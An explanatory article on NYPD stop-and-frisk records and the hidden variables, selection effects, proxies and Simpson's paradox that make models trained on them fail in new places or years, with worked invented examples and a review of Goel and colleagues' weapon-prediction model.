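# Hidden variables and spurious correlations in models trained on police stop records

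## What do police stop records contain, and what do they leave out?

Police stop records are the forms that officers fill in after they stop someone on the street. New York City's police department, the NYPD, has kept them for more than two decades and publishes them as a yearly data file. Researchers use the files to study how the police treat different groups and to train statistical models, for example to predict which stops will turn up a weapon. Such a model can learn only from what is on the forms. If something missing from the forms, such as the officer's orders that night, affected both whom the officer stopped and what the officer found, the model may learn a correlation that doesn't hold in another borough or another year.

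### Stop-and-frisk in New York

In a stop, an officer briefly detains a person on suspicion of a crime. The United States Supreme Court set the legal standard in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), and lawyers still call this a "Terry stop". The NYPD Monitor's *23rd Report* (2025) defines it as a detention in which the person is not free to leave. The officer needs "reasonable suspicion", which Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) explain in *Precinct or Prejudice* as facts the officer can put into words that would lead a reasonable person to suspect a past, present or future crime. A hunch is not enough. A frisk, a quick pat-down of the outer clothing, requires reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous. A search requires "probable cause", a higher standard.

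The NYPD adopted the practice widely in the early 1990s. Supporters argued that strict enforcement of weapon and drug laws would also reduce murder and armed robbery. Crime fell substantially in those years, but Goel and colleagues consider it hard to establish how much the stops contributed. Opponents argued that officers were violating the Fourth Amendment by stopping people without legal grounds, and the Fourteenth by doing so unequally by race.

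The table's yearly totals through 2024 come from *Stop-and-Frisk Data*, a compilation of the department's figures by the New York Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group. The 2025 total comes from the Red Hook Star-Revue's *A year of data reveals continuing racial disparities in NYPD encounters*.

| Year | Recorded stops | Share ending in neither arrest nor summons |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 97,296 | 82% |
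| 2011 | 685,724 | 88% |
| 2012 | 532,911 | 89% |
| 2013 | 191,851 | 88% |
| 2014 | 45,787 | 82% |
| 2021 | 8,947 | 61% |
| 2022 | 15,102 | 65% |
| 2024 | 25,386 | 69% |
| 2025 | 26,405 | – |

A class action challenged the practice in federal court. Police had twice stopped and frisked the lead plaintiff, David Floyd, a Black resident of the Bronx, once while he was helping a neighbour get back into his home, according to Amsterdam News. On August 12, 2013, in *Floyd v. City of New York*, Judge Shira Scheindlin ruled that the department's stop, frisk and search practices were unconstitutional. Her remedial order that day led to new policies, new training, a trial of body-worn cameras and oversight by an independent monitor. One resulting rule, described in the NYPD Monitor's *Resource Hub*, is relevant to statistical prediction because it bars officers from targeting members of a racial group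 on the grounds that the group appears more often in local data on crime suspects. Officers may consider race only as part of a specific and reliable description of a suspect.

Recorded stops began falling before the ruling. The 2012 total was 22% below the 2011 peak, and the 2013 total includes more than seven months before the judgment. By 2014 the count was 91% lower than in 2012. It has risen again since 2021, and the mix of stops has also changed. About 12% of stops led to an arrest or summons in 2011, compared with about 31% in 2024. A model trained on the peak years would therefore be applied to a rather different set of stops today.

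The racial shares of stops have changed much less. According to the NYCLU, from 2003 to 2024 Black New Yorkers made up 52% of people stopped and 23% of the population, Latino New Yorkers 31% and 29%, and white New Yorkers 10% and 33%. In 2024, 60% of stops were of Black people, 31% of Latino people and 6% of white people, apparently excluding stops with no race recorded on the form.

### The form, field by field

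In the years researchers have studied most, officers recorded stops on a form called the UF-250. They filled it out by hand until 2017, when the department moved to electronic forms. The table below groups the main fields that Goel and colleagues list and adds when each fact could first have been known.

| Field | What the officer enters | When the fact is available |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | Calendar date, hour and minute | Before the stop |
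| Place | Map coordinates; precinct; public housing, public transit or neither; inside or outside | Before the stop |
| The person | Sex, race, build, age, height, weight | By eye before the stop; the officer may learn more during it |
| How the stop began | Minutes of observation; whether the officer was in uniform; whether a radio call prompted the stop | Before the stop |
| Suspected crime | One of 113 categories, such as robbery or criminal possession of a weapon | Before the stop, by law |
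| Main reasons | Tick-boxes: furtive movements, suspicious bulge, suspicious object, suspicious clothing, fits description, casing, acting as lookout, actions of violent crime, drug transaction, other | Before the stop, on the officer's account |
| Additional reasons | Tick-boxes: high crime area, time of day, closeness to a crime scene, sights and sounds of crime, report from a witness, ongoing investigation, change of direction, evasive response, associating with criminals, other | Mostly before the stop |
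| What happened | Frisk, search, arrest, weapon found, drugs found | Only once the stop is under way |

The last column refers to when a fact existed, not when the officer recorded it. Officers complete the entire form after the stop, including the suspected crime and the reasons for suspicion. An officer must be able to name the suspected crime before acting, but nobody outside the encounter sees that suspicion until the officer already knows the outcome. The box for an evasive response raises another timing problem, since a response normally comes after the officer has begun to speak.

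Recorded race needs similar care. Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) point out in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* that the entry is the officer's classification of the person, made after the stop. It may differ from how that person identifies, and the records have no entry for anyone the officer didn't stop.

Between 2008 and 2012, officers frisked the person in 56% of recorded stops and searched in 9%. They made an arrest in 6% and issued a summons in another 6%.

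### Reasons written to a script

An officer who ticks "furtive movements" on the form is justifying a stop, and has an interest in making the justification sufficient. Goel and colleagues cite 2014 work by Jeffrey Fagan and Amanda Geller as evidence that officers follow "scripts of suspicion", using stock reasons to justify what they did. If so, the ticks partly reflect which reasons officers have learned to give.

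When "furtive movements" and "high crime area" appear together on form after form, it is difficult to tell from the forms alone whether officers saw much the same thing each time or knew which boxes would get past a supervisor. Goel and colleagues took some reassurance from supervisors' review of the forms, but recent audits suggest that this check is weak. In *Thirty-Second Report*, the court monitor's audit for October to December 2025, Denerstein (2026) judged 9% of reported stops, 24% of frisks and 25% of searches unlawful, while the reviewing supervisors judged 2%, 8% and 8% unlawful.

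The same audit found the lowest compliance in stops that began with the officer's own observation. Of these, 83% were lawful, compared with 95% of stops that followed a radio call and all 31 that followed information from a witness or complainant. A stock phrase would be hardest to catch in self-initiated stops, because no caller or witness has given an account to compare with the officer's. This is indirect evidence about scripts, since the auditors were assessing legality, and they did so more than ten years after the period that most of the research covers.

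How a stop began also helps predict its outcome. In the 2025 audit, half of the lawful radio-call stops ended in arrest, compared with 18% of the lawful stops that officers initiated themselves. The form has a box for radio calls but no field for what the dispatcher said.

### Who and what is missing

The largest gap in stop records is the people officers saw but did not stop. An officer who watches two people on a corner and detains one creates a record only for that person. Leavitt and colleagues describe the public file as a selected subset that contains only encounters that escalated to a stop. If officers apply different standards to different groups, the people in the file are not comparable across those groups, even when their forms look identical.

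New York has narrowed this gap slightly. Since the summer of 2024, the city's How Many Stops Act has required the police department to also report lower-level encounters, in which an officer questions someone with less than reasonable suspicion or no suspicion at all. The Red Hook Star-Revue found that police reported over 2.4 million encounters of all levels in 2025, 98% of them at the lowest level. The new figures still leave out people whom officers watched but did not approach.

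Then there are stops that officers never wrote up. The monitor's staff look for these by watching body-camera video and checking whether a stop report exists. The results depend heavily on which videos they watch:

- ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), a study from the City University of New York in which retired judges reviewed video from spring 2022, found no report for 23% of people in encounters that officers had themselves labelled as stops. The judges also found undocumented stops in 3% of the encounters that officers had labelled as low-level.
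- Denerstein found 7 unreported stops among 38 in the last quarter of 2025, or 18%. That leaves out encounters in which officers had not switched their cameras on, because there is no way to count them accurately.
- A corrected report that the NYPD Monitor published on October 6, 2026 found that 26% of the stops in its 2025 video sample had gone unreported. The sample contained a fixed number of videos from each category, however common the category was. Once the monitor's team reweighted the results to match the citywide mix, the rate fell to 18%, or more than 5,500 stops in the year.

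The monitor's reweighted estimate of 5,500 hidden stops is the best available for the city as a whole, but it required a difficult extrapolation. Low-level encounters are so numerous that a small error in the share of disguised stops among them changes the total greatly. Applying the 3% from the 2022 study to 2.4 million encounters would give about 70,000 hidden stops, more than ten times the monitor's estimate. The two studies used different years and samples, so 70,000 shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the true number, but the gap suggests that 5,500 is uncertain.

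Changes in underreporting can also create apparent trends. The NYPD Monitor estimated, after reweighting, that officers reported 60% of their stops in 2022 and 82% in 2024. Recorded stops rose by 68% between those years. Dividing each year's count by its reporting rate gives roughly 25,000 stops in 2022 and 31,000 in 2024, a rise of about 23%. These figures suggest that much of the recorded increase came from officers reporting a larger share of their stops.

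The files that Goel and colleagues analysed also contain no names, identifying numbers or demographic details for officers. Earlier research by Greg Ridgeway, which they summarise, estimated that 15 of 3,000 officers had stopped an unusually high number of Black and Hispanic people. Nobody could repeat that analysis without knowing which officer made each stop, or tell whether a pattern in one precinct comes from the neighbourhood or from a few officers who patrol it.

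Finally, a tick-box records very little of what the officer noticed. An officer can tick "suspicious bulge" for the outline of a pistol or for a phone in a jacket pocket. Tone of voice, a remembered face or a colleague's tip may have led to the stop without fitting any box. Researchers who study prediction call such factors hidden variables because they affect the records or the outcome, but the model never receives them.

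### One record as training data

An invented example shows how a stop form becomes data for a model. At 9.40 on a March evening in 2010, an officer stops a 19-year-old man outside a public housing block in Brooklyn. The suspected crime is criminal possession of a weapon, which makes this a weapon stop. The officer ticks "furtive movements" and "high crime area", frisks the man and finds nothing.

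A model's features are the facts it uses to make its prediction. Here they would include the hour, the precinct, the man's age and the two ticks, with each tick-box stored as 1 or 0. The label is the outcome the model should predict, here "weapon found", which is 0 for this stop. A frisk or an arrest cannot be a feature if the model is meant to judge whether a stop is worth making, because neither has happened when the officer decides.

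Training means adjusting the model until its predictions fit the labels on a large number of past records. A common choice is logistic regression, the method that Goel and colleagues used for their own weapon predictions. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present, and converts the total *s* into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the trained model has a starting value of −3.5 and weights of −0.4 for "furtive movements" and −0.1 for "high crime area", and the other features contribute nothing. The man's total is −4.0, and his predicted probability of carrying a weapon is 1.8%. If the officer had also ticked "suspicious bulge", which has a weight of +1.5, the total would be −2.5 and the probability 7.6%. These weights describe how ticked boxes and weapons were associated in the training records, but not why.

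A classifier turns the probability into a decision, for instance by flagging every case above 5%. Precision and recall measure how well it does this. For example, a classifier might flag 100 of 1,000 weapon stops, including 20 of the 30 that turned up a weapon. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are true positives, is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Its recall, the share of all positives that it flags, is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here, because a classifier that flagged nobody would be right 97% of the time but find no weapons.

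The hit rate is the share of stops or searches that find what the officer was looking for. In this example, the hit rate across all 1,000 stops is 3%. Among the flagged stops, it equals the classifier's precision.

The label "no weapon found" can mean that an officer frisked the person and found nothing, or that the officer never frisked them. People whom officers never stopped have no label. The outcome is therefore known only where someone chose to act, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. A precision of 20% applies to people like those whom officers stopped and checked, and may not apply to passers-by.

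### Why researchers use these records

The files are large and free to download. The 2008–2012 data alone contain 2.9 million stops, including 760,502 weapon stops. The files also record an outcome for each stop. Goel and colleagues chose weapon stops partly because whether a weapon was found tests the stated suspicion more directly than whether an arrest was made. An arrest may be for something else, and it depends more on the officer's discretion.

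The records are also a natural place to test whether a method copes with missing information, because so many people have argued over what is missing. A court has ruled on the stop decisions using these same data, and statisticians have disagreed about them for years. In the literature that Goel and colleagues review, one group found that officers stopped minorities more often than local crime rates would explain, another found a smaller disparity, and a third found no evidence of racial bias.

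These records are not a standard benchmark, though. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness in machine learning published between 2014 and mid-2021. Nine datasets appeared in ten or more of the articles, and stop-and-frisk was not one of them. The two most used were Adult, a set of census records, with 118 uses, and COMPAS, a set of criminal risk scores, with 81.

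## How can an unrecorded variable create a correlation that fails elsewhere?

A model trained on stop forms estimates how often stops with a given set of boxes ticked turned up a weapon. Stops with the same boxes ticked can come from very different situations. For example, officers in one precinct may mostly follow up calls from witnesses, while officers in another mostly act on their own suspicion. The model's estimate is an average over all these situations. If the mix of situations is different where the model is later used, the true average there will differ, even if nothing has changed within any one situation.

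### The average inside a prediction

Let x be the features, y the label and c a hidden variable, for example the place of the stop in a model that receives only the tick-boxes. The model estimates P(y | x), the probability of the label given the features. The law of total probability splits this into parts:

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) · P(c | x)

The sum runs over every value of c. The first factor is the chance of finding a weapon given both the ticks and the place. The second factor, which acts as a weight, is the share of stops with those ticks that came from that place. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024) uses this decomposition to explain why classifiers fail in new settings. The first factor stays the same between training and use, but the weights change.

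Bayes' rule shows what the weights depend on:

P(c | x) = P(x | c) · P(c) / Σ_c′ P(x | c′) · P(c′)

Here P(c) is the place's share of all stops, and P(x | c) is how often officers there tick those boxes. A police department can therefore change how well a model predicts by moving patrols from one place to another, even if officers behave the same way and the same number of people carry weapons.

A hidden variable can create a correlation between a feature and the label only if it is related to both. If place were unrelated to the ticks, ticked and unticked stops would come from the same mix of places. A different mix wouldn't affect the correlation if place made no difference to the outcome once the ticks were known.

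New York's stop records seem to meet both requirements. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) trained a classifier to predict whether a stop took place in Manhattan or Brooklyn. Its accuracy was 61.3% with the recorded features alone and 65.9% when they added whether the stop ended in arrest. Adding arrest would not have helped if stops with the same features were equally likely to end in arrest in both boroughs. The gain is modest, and the label was arrest rather than a weapon, but it suggests that borough matters beyond what the features capture.

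### An invented example with two places

The numbers in this example are invented. In place A, officers find a weapon in 10% of stops and tick "furtive movements" in 20%. In place B, they find a weapon in 2% and tick the box in 80%. Within each place, officers find weapons at the same rate whether or not they ticked the box. An analyst pools 1,000 stops from each place.

| | Place A | Place B | Pooled |
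|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked stops | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Weapons found in ticked stops | 20 (10%) | 16 (2%) | 36 (3.6%) |
| Unticked stops | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Weapons found in unticked stops | 80 (10%) | 4 (2%) | 84 (8.4%) |

In the pooled data, ticked stops are less than half as likely as unticked stops to turn up a weapon. A logistic regression trained only on the tick-box would learn an intercept of about −2.4 and a weight of about −0.9 for "furtive movements". The tick helps predict weapons only because it helps predict the place, since 80% of ticked stops come from B. If the analyst added place as a feature, the weight on the tick would fall to zero.

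Now suppose that 90% of 10,000 stops come from place A. A has 1,800 ticked stops, 180 of them with weapons, and B has 800, 16 of them with weapons. The hit rate is then 196 out of 2,600, or about 7.5%, for ticked stops and 724 out of 7,400, or about 9.8%, for unticked stops. The gap has shrunk from 4.8 percentage points to 2.2. The original model would still predict 3.6% for a ticked stop, less than half the true rate.

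The effect on decisions can be worse than the effect on probabilities. Suppose the model flags every stop with a predicted chance above 5%, which here means every unticked stop. On the pooled data, its precision is 8.4%, compared with 6% for flagging stops at random, and its recall is 70%. In place B alone, it would flag 200 of 1,000 stops and catch 4 of 20 weapons, the same as the average for 200 stops chosen at random. In place A alone, its precision would rise to 10%, but random flagging would also achieve 10% there. An evaluator who looked only at precision would miss that the model was no better than random flagging in either place.

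Hit rates can realistically differ fivefold between places. *Stop and Frisk Around the Country* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) compared police data from 16 large American cities between 2019 and 2023. Depending on the city, 2% to 9% of frisks turned up a gun. The share that turned up any contraband ranged from 18% in Washington to 74% in San Francisco. The study found no strong or consistent relationship between these differences and the cities' crime rates, demographics or police resources. Someone taking a model to a new city would therefore struggle to guess that city's hit rate from public statistics.

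### When the prediction carries over

Many methods for moving a model from one setting to another assume covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes but the chance of the label given the features does not:

p_train(y | x) = p_test(y | x)

The two-place example violates this assumption. Srivastava and colleagues replace it with a condition that includes the hidden variable:

p_train(y | x, c) = p_test(y | x, c)

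The condition means that two stops with the same ticks in the same place have the same chance of producing a weapon, whether they are in the training data or among the stops the model is used on later. It holds in the invented example because each place keeps its own hit rate. A model that receives only x still makes errors, but the whole error comes from the changed mix of places, so someone who knew c could correct for it.

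Whether the condition holds depends on how stops end up in the training data. Srivastava and colleagues represent this with a selector variable z, which is 0 for a training case and 1 for a later case. A causal graph then has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. For the two-place example, it looks like this:

```
tick-box (x)  ←  place (c)  →  weapon found (y)
                     ↓
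             training or use (z)
```

Place affects how often officers tick the box and how often they find a weapon. Place also affects whether a stop is in the training data, because the two data sets take different proportions of their stops from each place.

Information can pass between two variables along any path that connects them, even against the direction of the arrows, unless something blocks it. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, set out the standard rules:

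- In a chain (a → b → c) or a fork (a ← b → c), the path is open, and holding the middle variable fixed blocks it.
- In a collider (a → b ← c), the path is closed, and holding the middle variable or one of its effects fixed opens it.

A set of variables "d-separates" two others if holding the set fixed blocks every path between them. Srivastava and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that their condition holds whenever x and c together d-separate z from y. In the graph above, the only path from z to y is the fork through place. Fixing the place blocks this path, so the condition holds, but fixing only the tick-box leaves it open, which is why covariate shift fails. Srivastava and colleagues introduce the criterion as necessary and sufficient, but the proposition shows only that it is sufficient. The two probabilities could still happen to be equal when a path is open.

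The condition fails if c leaves out something important. Suppose the training stops date from 2011 and the later ones from 2024, and officers became more selective between those years. The year then affects both which data set a stop belongs to and how likely it is to turn up a weapon, and fixing the place doesn't block that path. Place alone is unlikely to be enough in New York, where stops led to an arrest or summons far more often in 2024 than in 2011. The condition can also fail if the outcome itself affects selection, for instance if the training file includes every stop that found a weapon but only a sample of the rest. That adds a direct arrow from y to z, which no other variable can block.

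Reddy and colleagues explain that covariate shift still holds when the hidden variable affects the label only through the features. For example, new patrol orders might raise the share of stops that begin with a radio call. If the radio-call box captured everything about those orders that mattered for finding weapons, P(y | x) would stay the same. When the hidden variable affects both features and label directly, P(y | x) can change, but the joint distribution of features and label for each value of the hidden variable stays fixed. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) makes a similar assumption, that only the distribution of the unobserved common cause changes. This is hard to check because nobody has recorded that variable.

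### Confounders and Simpson's paradox

Place is an unmeasured confounder in the two-place example because it influences both the tick and the outcome. In real stop records, the strength of the officer's suspicion is another likely confounder. In *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas*, Grunwald and Fagan (2019) studied more than two million New York stops from 2007 to 2012. After controlling for the other reasons on the form, they found that stops in which the officer had ticked "high crime area" were less likely to produce an arrest or a weapon. They suggest that officers may tick this box to make their weakest stops look justified. Weak suspicion would then lead to both the tick and the search that found nothing, and the form has no field for its strength. If supervisors stopped accepting the box as a justification, the correlation could disappear within weeks, with no change in who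 carried weapons. Fagan was an expert witness for the plaintiffs in *Floyd*, but the proposed mechanism doesn't depend on the legal argument.

Confounding of this kind can produce Simpson's paradox, in which dividing a population into groups makes an association appear, disappear or reverse. The two-place example is a special case in which the association exists in the whole population but not within any group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) calls this case Yule's Association Paradox.

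A small change to the invented numbers reverses the correlation. Suppose place A has 24 weapons in its 200 ticked stops (12%) and 76 in its 800 unticked stops (9.5%), while place B has 18 in its 800 ticked stops (2.25%) and 2 in its 200 unticked stops (1%). Ticked stops now have the higher hit rate in each place but the lower one in the pooled data, at 4.2% against 7.8%, because most of them took place in B, where weapons are found less often. A model trained on the pooled data would learn that ticked stops are less likely to find a weapon, which is wrong in both places.

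Each version requires the groups to differ in both the feature and the outcome. If officers in A and B ticked the box equally often, pooling the stops could not create a link that was absent in both places. A model can also fail badly even when the correlation does not reverse. In the example with 90% of stops from A, unticked stops still had the higher hit rate, but the model's prediction for ticked stops was less than half the true figure.

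Simpson's paradox also affects comparisons of how police treat different groups. *The Insufficiency of Statistics for Detecting Racial Discrimination by Police* (Weinberger, 2023) describes a city where police stop minority and other residents at the same overall rate, yet stop minority residents at a higher rate in every district. Whether the overall or the district figures are the right ones depends on what causes what. If a third variable influences both the feature and the outcome, an analyst who wants to estimate the feature's effect should hold that variable fixed. If the feature influences the third variable, which then influences the outcome, the third variable is a mediator, and holding it fixed would remove part of the effect. Weinberger's example of a mediator is the use of public space, since race might affect where people live and so how much time they spend in public, where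 police can see them.

The same data can fit both causal structures, so statistical analysis can't determine which is correct without outside knowledge. The distinction matters less for someone who only wants predictions, because a hidden mediator can also make P(y | x) unstable if its relationship with the feature differs between places.

### When the same tick means different things

A hidden variable can also change what a feature indicates. Statisticians call such a variable an effect modifier. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate it with a simulation in which a model predicts pregnancy from patients' own reports and a noisier clinical measurement. Each report is x₁ = c · y, where y is the truth and c is 1 for an honest patient and −1 for one who lies. If 5% of patients lie, the average of c is 0.9, and the reports are usually true. Among adolescents who lie 80% of the time, the average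 is −0.6, and most reports are false. A model trained mostly on honest adults would rely on the reports and do badly on the adolescents.

In one invented precinct, officers tick "furtive movements" only when a person seems to be hiding something, and they find weapons in 12% of ticked stops and 4% of unticked ones. In another, officers tick the box from habit, and both rates are 6%. A model trained in the first precinct would predict twice the true rate for ticked stops in the second. A simple logistic regression trained on both precincts would need a feature for the combination of tick and precinct, as well as one for the precinct itself, because otherwise it would give the tick the same weight in both.

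The association differs between the precincts instead of changing in the same way in all of them, so this isn't Simpson's paradox. The hidden variable doesn't need to affect whether people carry weapons. If carrying a weapon makes people move furtively, and local habit affects how readily officers tick the box for furtive movement, then the tick is a collider between weapon and habit, and the two become correlated among ticked stops.

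The meaning of a tick in the "high crime area" box probably depends on which officer made the stop. Grunwald and Fagan had anonymous identifiers for officers, which the files used by Goel and colleagues lacked. Even allowing for the area of the city, about a quarter of officers ticked the box in just 25% of their stops, while another 40% ticked it in more than 75%. Crime rates explained only about 1% of the variation in its use, whereas a statistical model that included the officer and the small census area explained about 41%. A tick carries very little information when the officer nearly always uses the box, but a model without officer identities must treat it the same as a tick from an officer who rarely does.

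### Selection into the records

Some correlations exist in stop records only because of how officers chose whom to stop. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people walk past a group of officers, and 1,000 of them have a visible bulge in their clothing. A colleague has tipped off the officers about 200 of the 10,000, including 20 who have a bulge. The officers stop everyone who has a bulge or was named in a tip, but the stop form has no box for tips. Among people named in tips, 30% carry a weapon, compared with 2% of everyone else, and in both groups people with a bulge are as likely to carry one as people without.

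Of the 1,000 people stopped with a bulge, about 26 have a weapon, a hit rate of 2.6%. The other 180 people stopped had no bulge but were all named in tips, and 54 have a weapon, or 30%. In the stop records, a bulge therefore looks like strong evidence that someone is unarmed. Among all passers-by, about 2.6% have a weapon, with or without a bulge.

The stop is a collider because both the bulge and the tip can cause it. The problem isn't confounding, since no variable influences both the bulge and the weapon. Weinberger notes that studying only people whom the police stopped amounts to holding the stop fixed, which can open a path between the bulge and the weapon that is closed in the wider population. The correlation would change if officers received more tips or began to ignore bulges, and it would mislead anyone who used the model to decide whom to stop. Missing outcomes for people whom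 officers stopped but didn't search, a form of selective labels, would add further distortion.

### A feature that stands in for another

A proxy is a recorded feature that carries information about something the model doesn't receive. Precinct can be a proxy for race because New York's neighbourhoods differ so much in their racial make-up. If a developer deleted the race column but kept precinct, the model could still give systematically different scores to different racial groups. Goel and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic people were disproportionately involved in stops with a low chance of finding a weapon, partly because the policy was so concentrated in particular areas. Precinct, race and hit rate are therefore correlated in the data.

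The "high crime area" box may also be a proxy. In Grunwald and Fagan's analysis, officers were about 4.5 percentage points more likely to tick it in an area where every resident was Black than in one with no Black residents. The difference between the city's most violent area and its safest was about 2.2 points. A model that used this box might therefore pick up some information about a neighbourhood's racial composition from a variable labelled as crime.

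If a model trained without race uses the precinct as a proxy for it, the weight learned for the precinct will be out of date once the neighbourhood's racial makeup changes. Putting race back into the model would help a researcher measure how much the precinct stood in for it, but New York officers are not allowed to use race as a general predictor when deciding whom to stop.

Proxies can also help. Reddy and colleagues simulated several environments in which y rose with x, while a hidden confounder differed between them. A regression on x alone predicted that y would fall as x rose. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean and spread of x, corrected the direction, and adding a proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further. In stop records, the precinct might be a proxy for unrecorded patrol orders and so make a model more accurate, but including it can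 also raise concerns about fairness.

### What makes a correlation spurious?

In statistics, a spurious correlation arises from chance or a third variable instead of from one variable causing the other. This definition doesn't identify which correlations will fail. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, and changing the tide would not change the light. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, so someone could use moonlight to predict the tides reasonably well.

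The tick-box in the two-place example could be just as dependable if the two places always contributed equal numbers of stops and officers kept their habits. Ticked stops would then have a 3.6% hit rate every year. The model would be useful for predictions about the pool as a whole, though it would still be wrong about each place.

A feature with a sound causal basis can also be unstable. A pistol under a jacket causes a bulge, but in January gloves and a thick scarf can cause one too. A model trained on summer stops might therefore give bulges too much weight in winter.

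Machine-learning researchers use "spurious" in several ways. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) starts from the statistical meaning, but under its formal definition a spurious attribute is "non-predictive" of the label. That definition does not fit the tick-box well, because the tick-box does predict weapons in the pooled data. In a close reading of 65 papers, Bell and Wang found that very few relied on formal causal definitions. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it did not generalise to new data, because a human would not use it or because it was harmful.

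These objections can lead to different verdicts on the same feature. Officers use "high crime area" themselves, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) that it can be relevant to reasonable suspicion. But its meaning varies between officers, and their use of it varies with the racial make-up of an area, so there is reason to doubt that it would generalise and to worry about harm.

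When a model will be used in different places, it matters whether the link survives when the hidden variable is held fixed or its distribution changes. Deleting every feature that isn't a cause of the label is a poor substitute for checking this. Reddy and colleagues discuss a study by Nastl and Hardt of 16 data sets, in which models that used all the available features did better than models restricted to causal ones, both on familiar data and in new settings. They attribute this to hidden confounding, since a non-causal feature can carry information about an unrecorded variable.

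### What more data can and cannot fix

A larger sample reduces random error. With 36 weapons in 1,000 ticked stops, the estimated hit rate of 3.6% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. With 100 times as many stops from the same two places in the same proportions, the margin would be about 0.1 points. Bell and Wang show how a chance correlation between the moon's phase and air quality disappears in a new sample. The link between ticks and weapons would remain, because it comes from the difference between the places, so the analyst would become more certain of a hit rate that is wrong for both places.

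Uneven data collection can also change the tick-box's apparent effect. Adding 8,000 stops from place A to the original 2,000 gives the mix in which A supplies 90% of stops. The apparent effect would fall by more than half, although nobody had learned anything new about either place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that simply pooling patients from different medical studies can reverse the direction of an effect.

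Recording the hidden variable is much more useful. If the form included place, a model could learn that the tick-box has no predictive value in either A or B. It still couldn't predict the hit rate in a third place if it had no data from there.

Unlabelled forms from a new area can sometimes help as well. If the new area contains only the two kinds of place already known, and a share *a* of its stops come from the kind represented by A, officers will tick the box in a fraction *t* of stops:

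t = 0.2a + 0.8(1 − a)

A tick rate of 26% therefore implies that *a* is 90%. The analyst could correct the predictions to 7.5% and 9.8% without searching anyone. This works only if officers' habits have stayed the same. If all the stops came from B, and officers there had cut their tick rate from 80% to 26%, the calculation would give the same answer, but the true hit rate would be 2%. With three kinds of place, a single tick rate wouldn't be enough to work out the mix.

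If the hidden variable is unavailable, researchers can look for proxies, but a proxy may have the same value in different situations. For instance, two patrol teams in the same precinct share a precinct number even if their orders differ. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) addresses this problem by combining an imperfect proxy with labelled data from several settings. The approach still assumes that the features, proxy and outcome relate to the hidden variable in the same way in the new setting. For stop records, that means assuming that a given patrol order leads officers to stop the same kinds of people and tick the same boxes wherever a department issues it.

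## How much does place explain in New York's stop records?

The chance of finding a weapon depended heavily on where a stop took place. Goel and colleagues estimated that hit rates for weapon stops ranged from below 1% in some public housing to above 30% on public transit in certain precincts. Across the city, the hit rate for white people was 4.5 times the rate for Black people, but within the same precinct and type of location, the ratio averaged 2.0. Place therefore explains a large part of the gap in these data. How to interpret the remaining gap depends on what an analyst compares and whether the police department had good reasons for sending its officers where it did.

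### Estimating the chance of a weapon

Goel and colleagues estimated how likely each weapon stop was to turn up a weapon, using only facts officers could have known beforehand. They trained a logistic regression on 301,513 weapon stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested it on 288,158 from 2011 and 2012. The features included the person's race, sex, age and build, the time, the reasons the officer ticked and whether a radio call had prompted the stop. The model also included every pairwise combination of features, 7,705 variables in all, so a "suspicious object" could count for more in one precinct than in another.

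Location entered the model in several ways. Each precinct had its own indicator, a variable equal to 1 for stops in that precinct and 0 elsewhere, and others marked public housing and public transit. Each stop also had a "local hit rate", an average over a year's weapon stops that gives more weight to those nearby. For a place s and a year t, it is:

h_t(s) = Σ_i y_i · exp(−d(s, s_i)² / 2) / Σ_i exp(−d(s, s_i)² / 2)

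Here y_i is 1 if police found a weapon in stop i and 0 otherwise, and d(s, s_i) is the distance in kilometres between s and stop i. A stop at s has a weight of 1, a stop one kilometre away has a weight of 0.61, and a stop three kilometres away has a weight of about 0.01. The model used the previous year's rate so that no prediction relied on outcomes the police could not yet have known.

The local hit rate is a proxy for much that the form doesn't record, including how many people nearby carried weapons and how readily officers made stops. It can't separate these two factors, because a low rate could mean that few people were armed or that officers were stopping almost anyone.

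Given one test stop that found a weapon and one that didn't, the model assigned the higher probability to the first 83% of the time. Its predictions also matched observed hit rates across precincts and racial groups. Its ten largest negative weights each involved a particular precinct. The largest was for "suspicious clothing" in precinct 69, which fits the idea that the same ticked box can mean different things in different places.

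Officers found a weapon in 3% of the test stops. The model's estimated chance of finding one was at most 1% in 43% of all test stops, and below 0.5% in 19%. The 6% of stops that the model ranked highest would have recovered half of the weapons, so about 25% of those stops would have turned up a weapon. Recovering 90% of the weapons would have taken 58% of the stops. Most of these weapons were knives. Guns made up about 12% of the weapons found between 2008 and 2012.

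Goel and colleagues also built a rule simple enough for an officer to use on patrol. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge, and one for sights or sounds of crime. The officer then compares the total with a threshold for the area. This rule would have recovered half of the weapons with 8% of the stops. A version with a single threshold for the whole city did considerably worse.

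Both the model and the rule apply only to people officers would have stopped anyway. Their usefulness also depends on officers' habits, which changed quickly. Officers made 33,683 weapon stops in the last four months of 2012 and 3,985 in the same months of 2013, and the hit rate rose from 3% to 11%. Goel and colleagues estimated that the same number of stops as in 2013, chosen using the model, would have had a hit rate of 17%.

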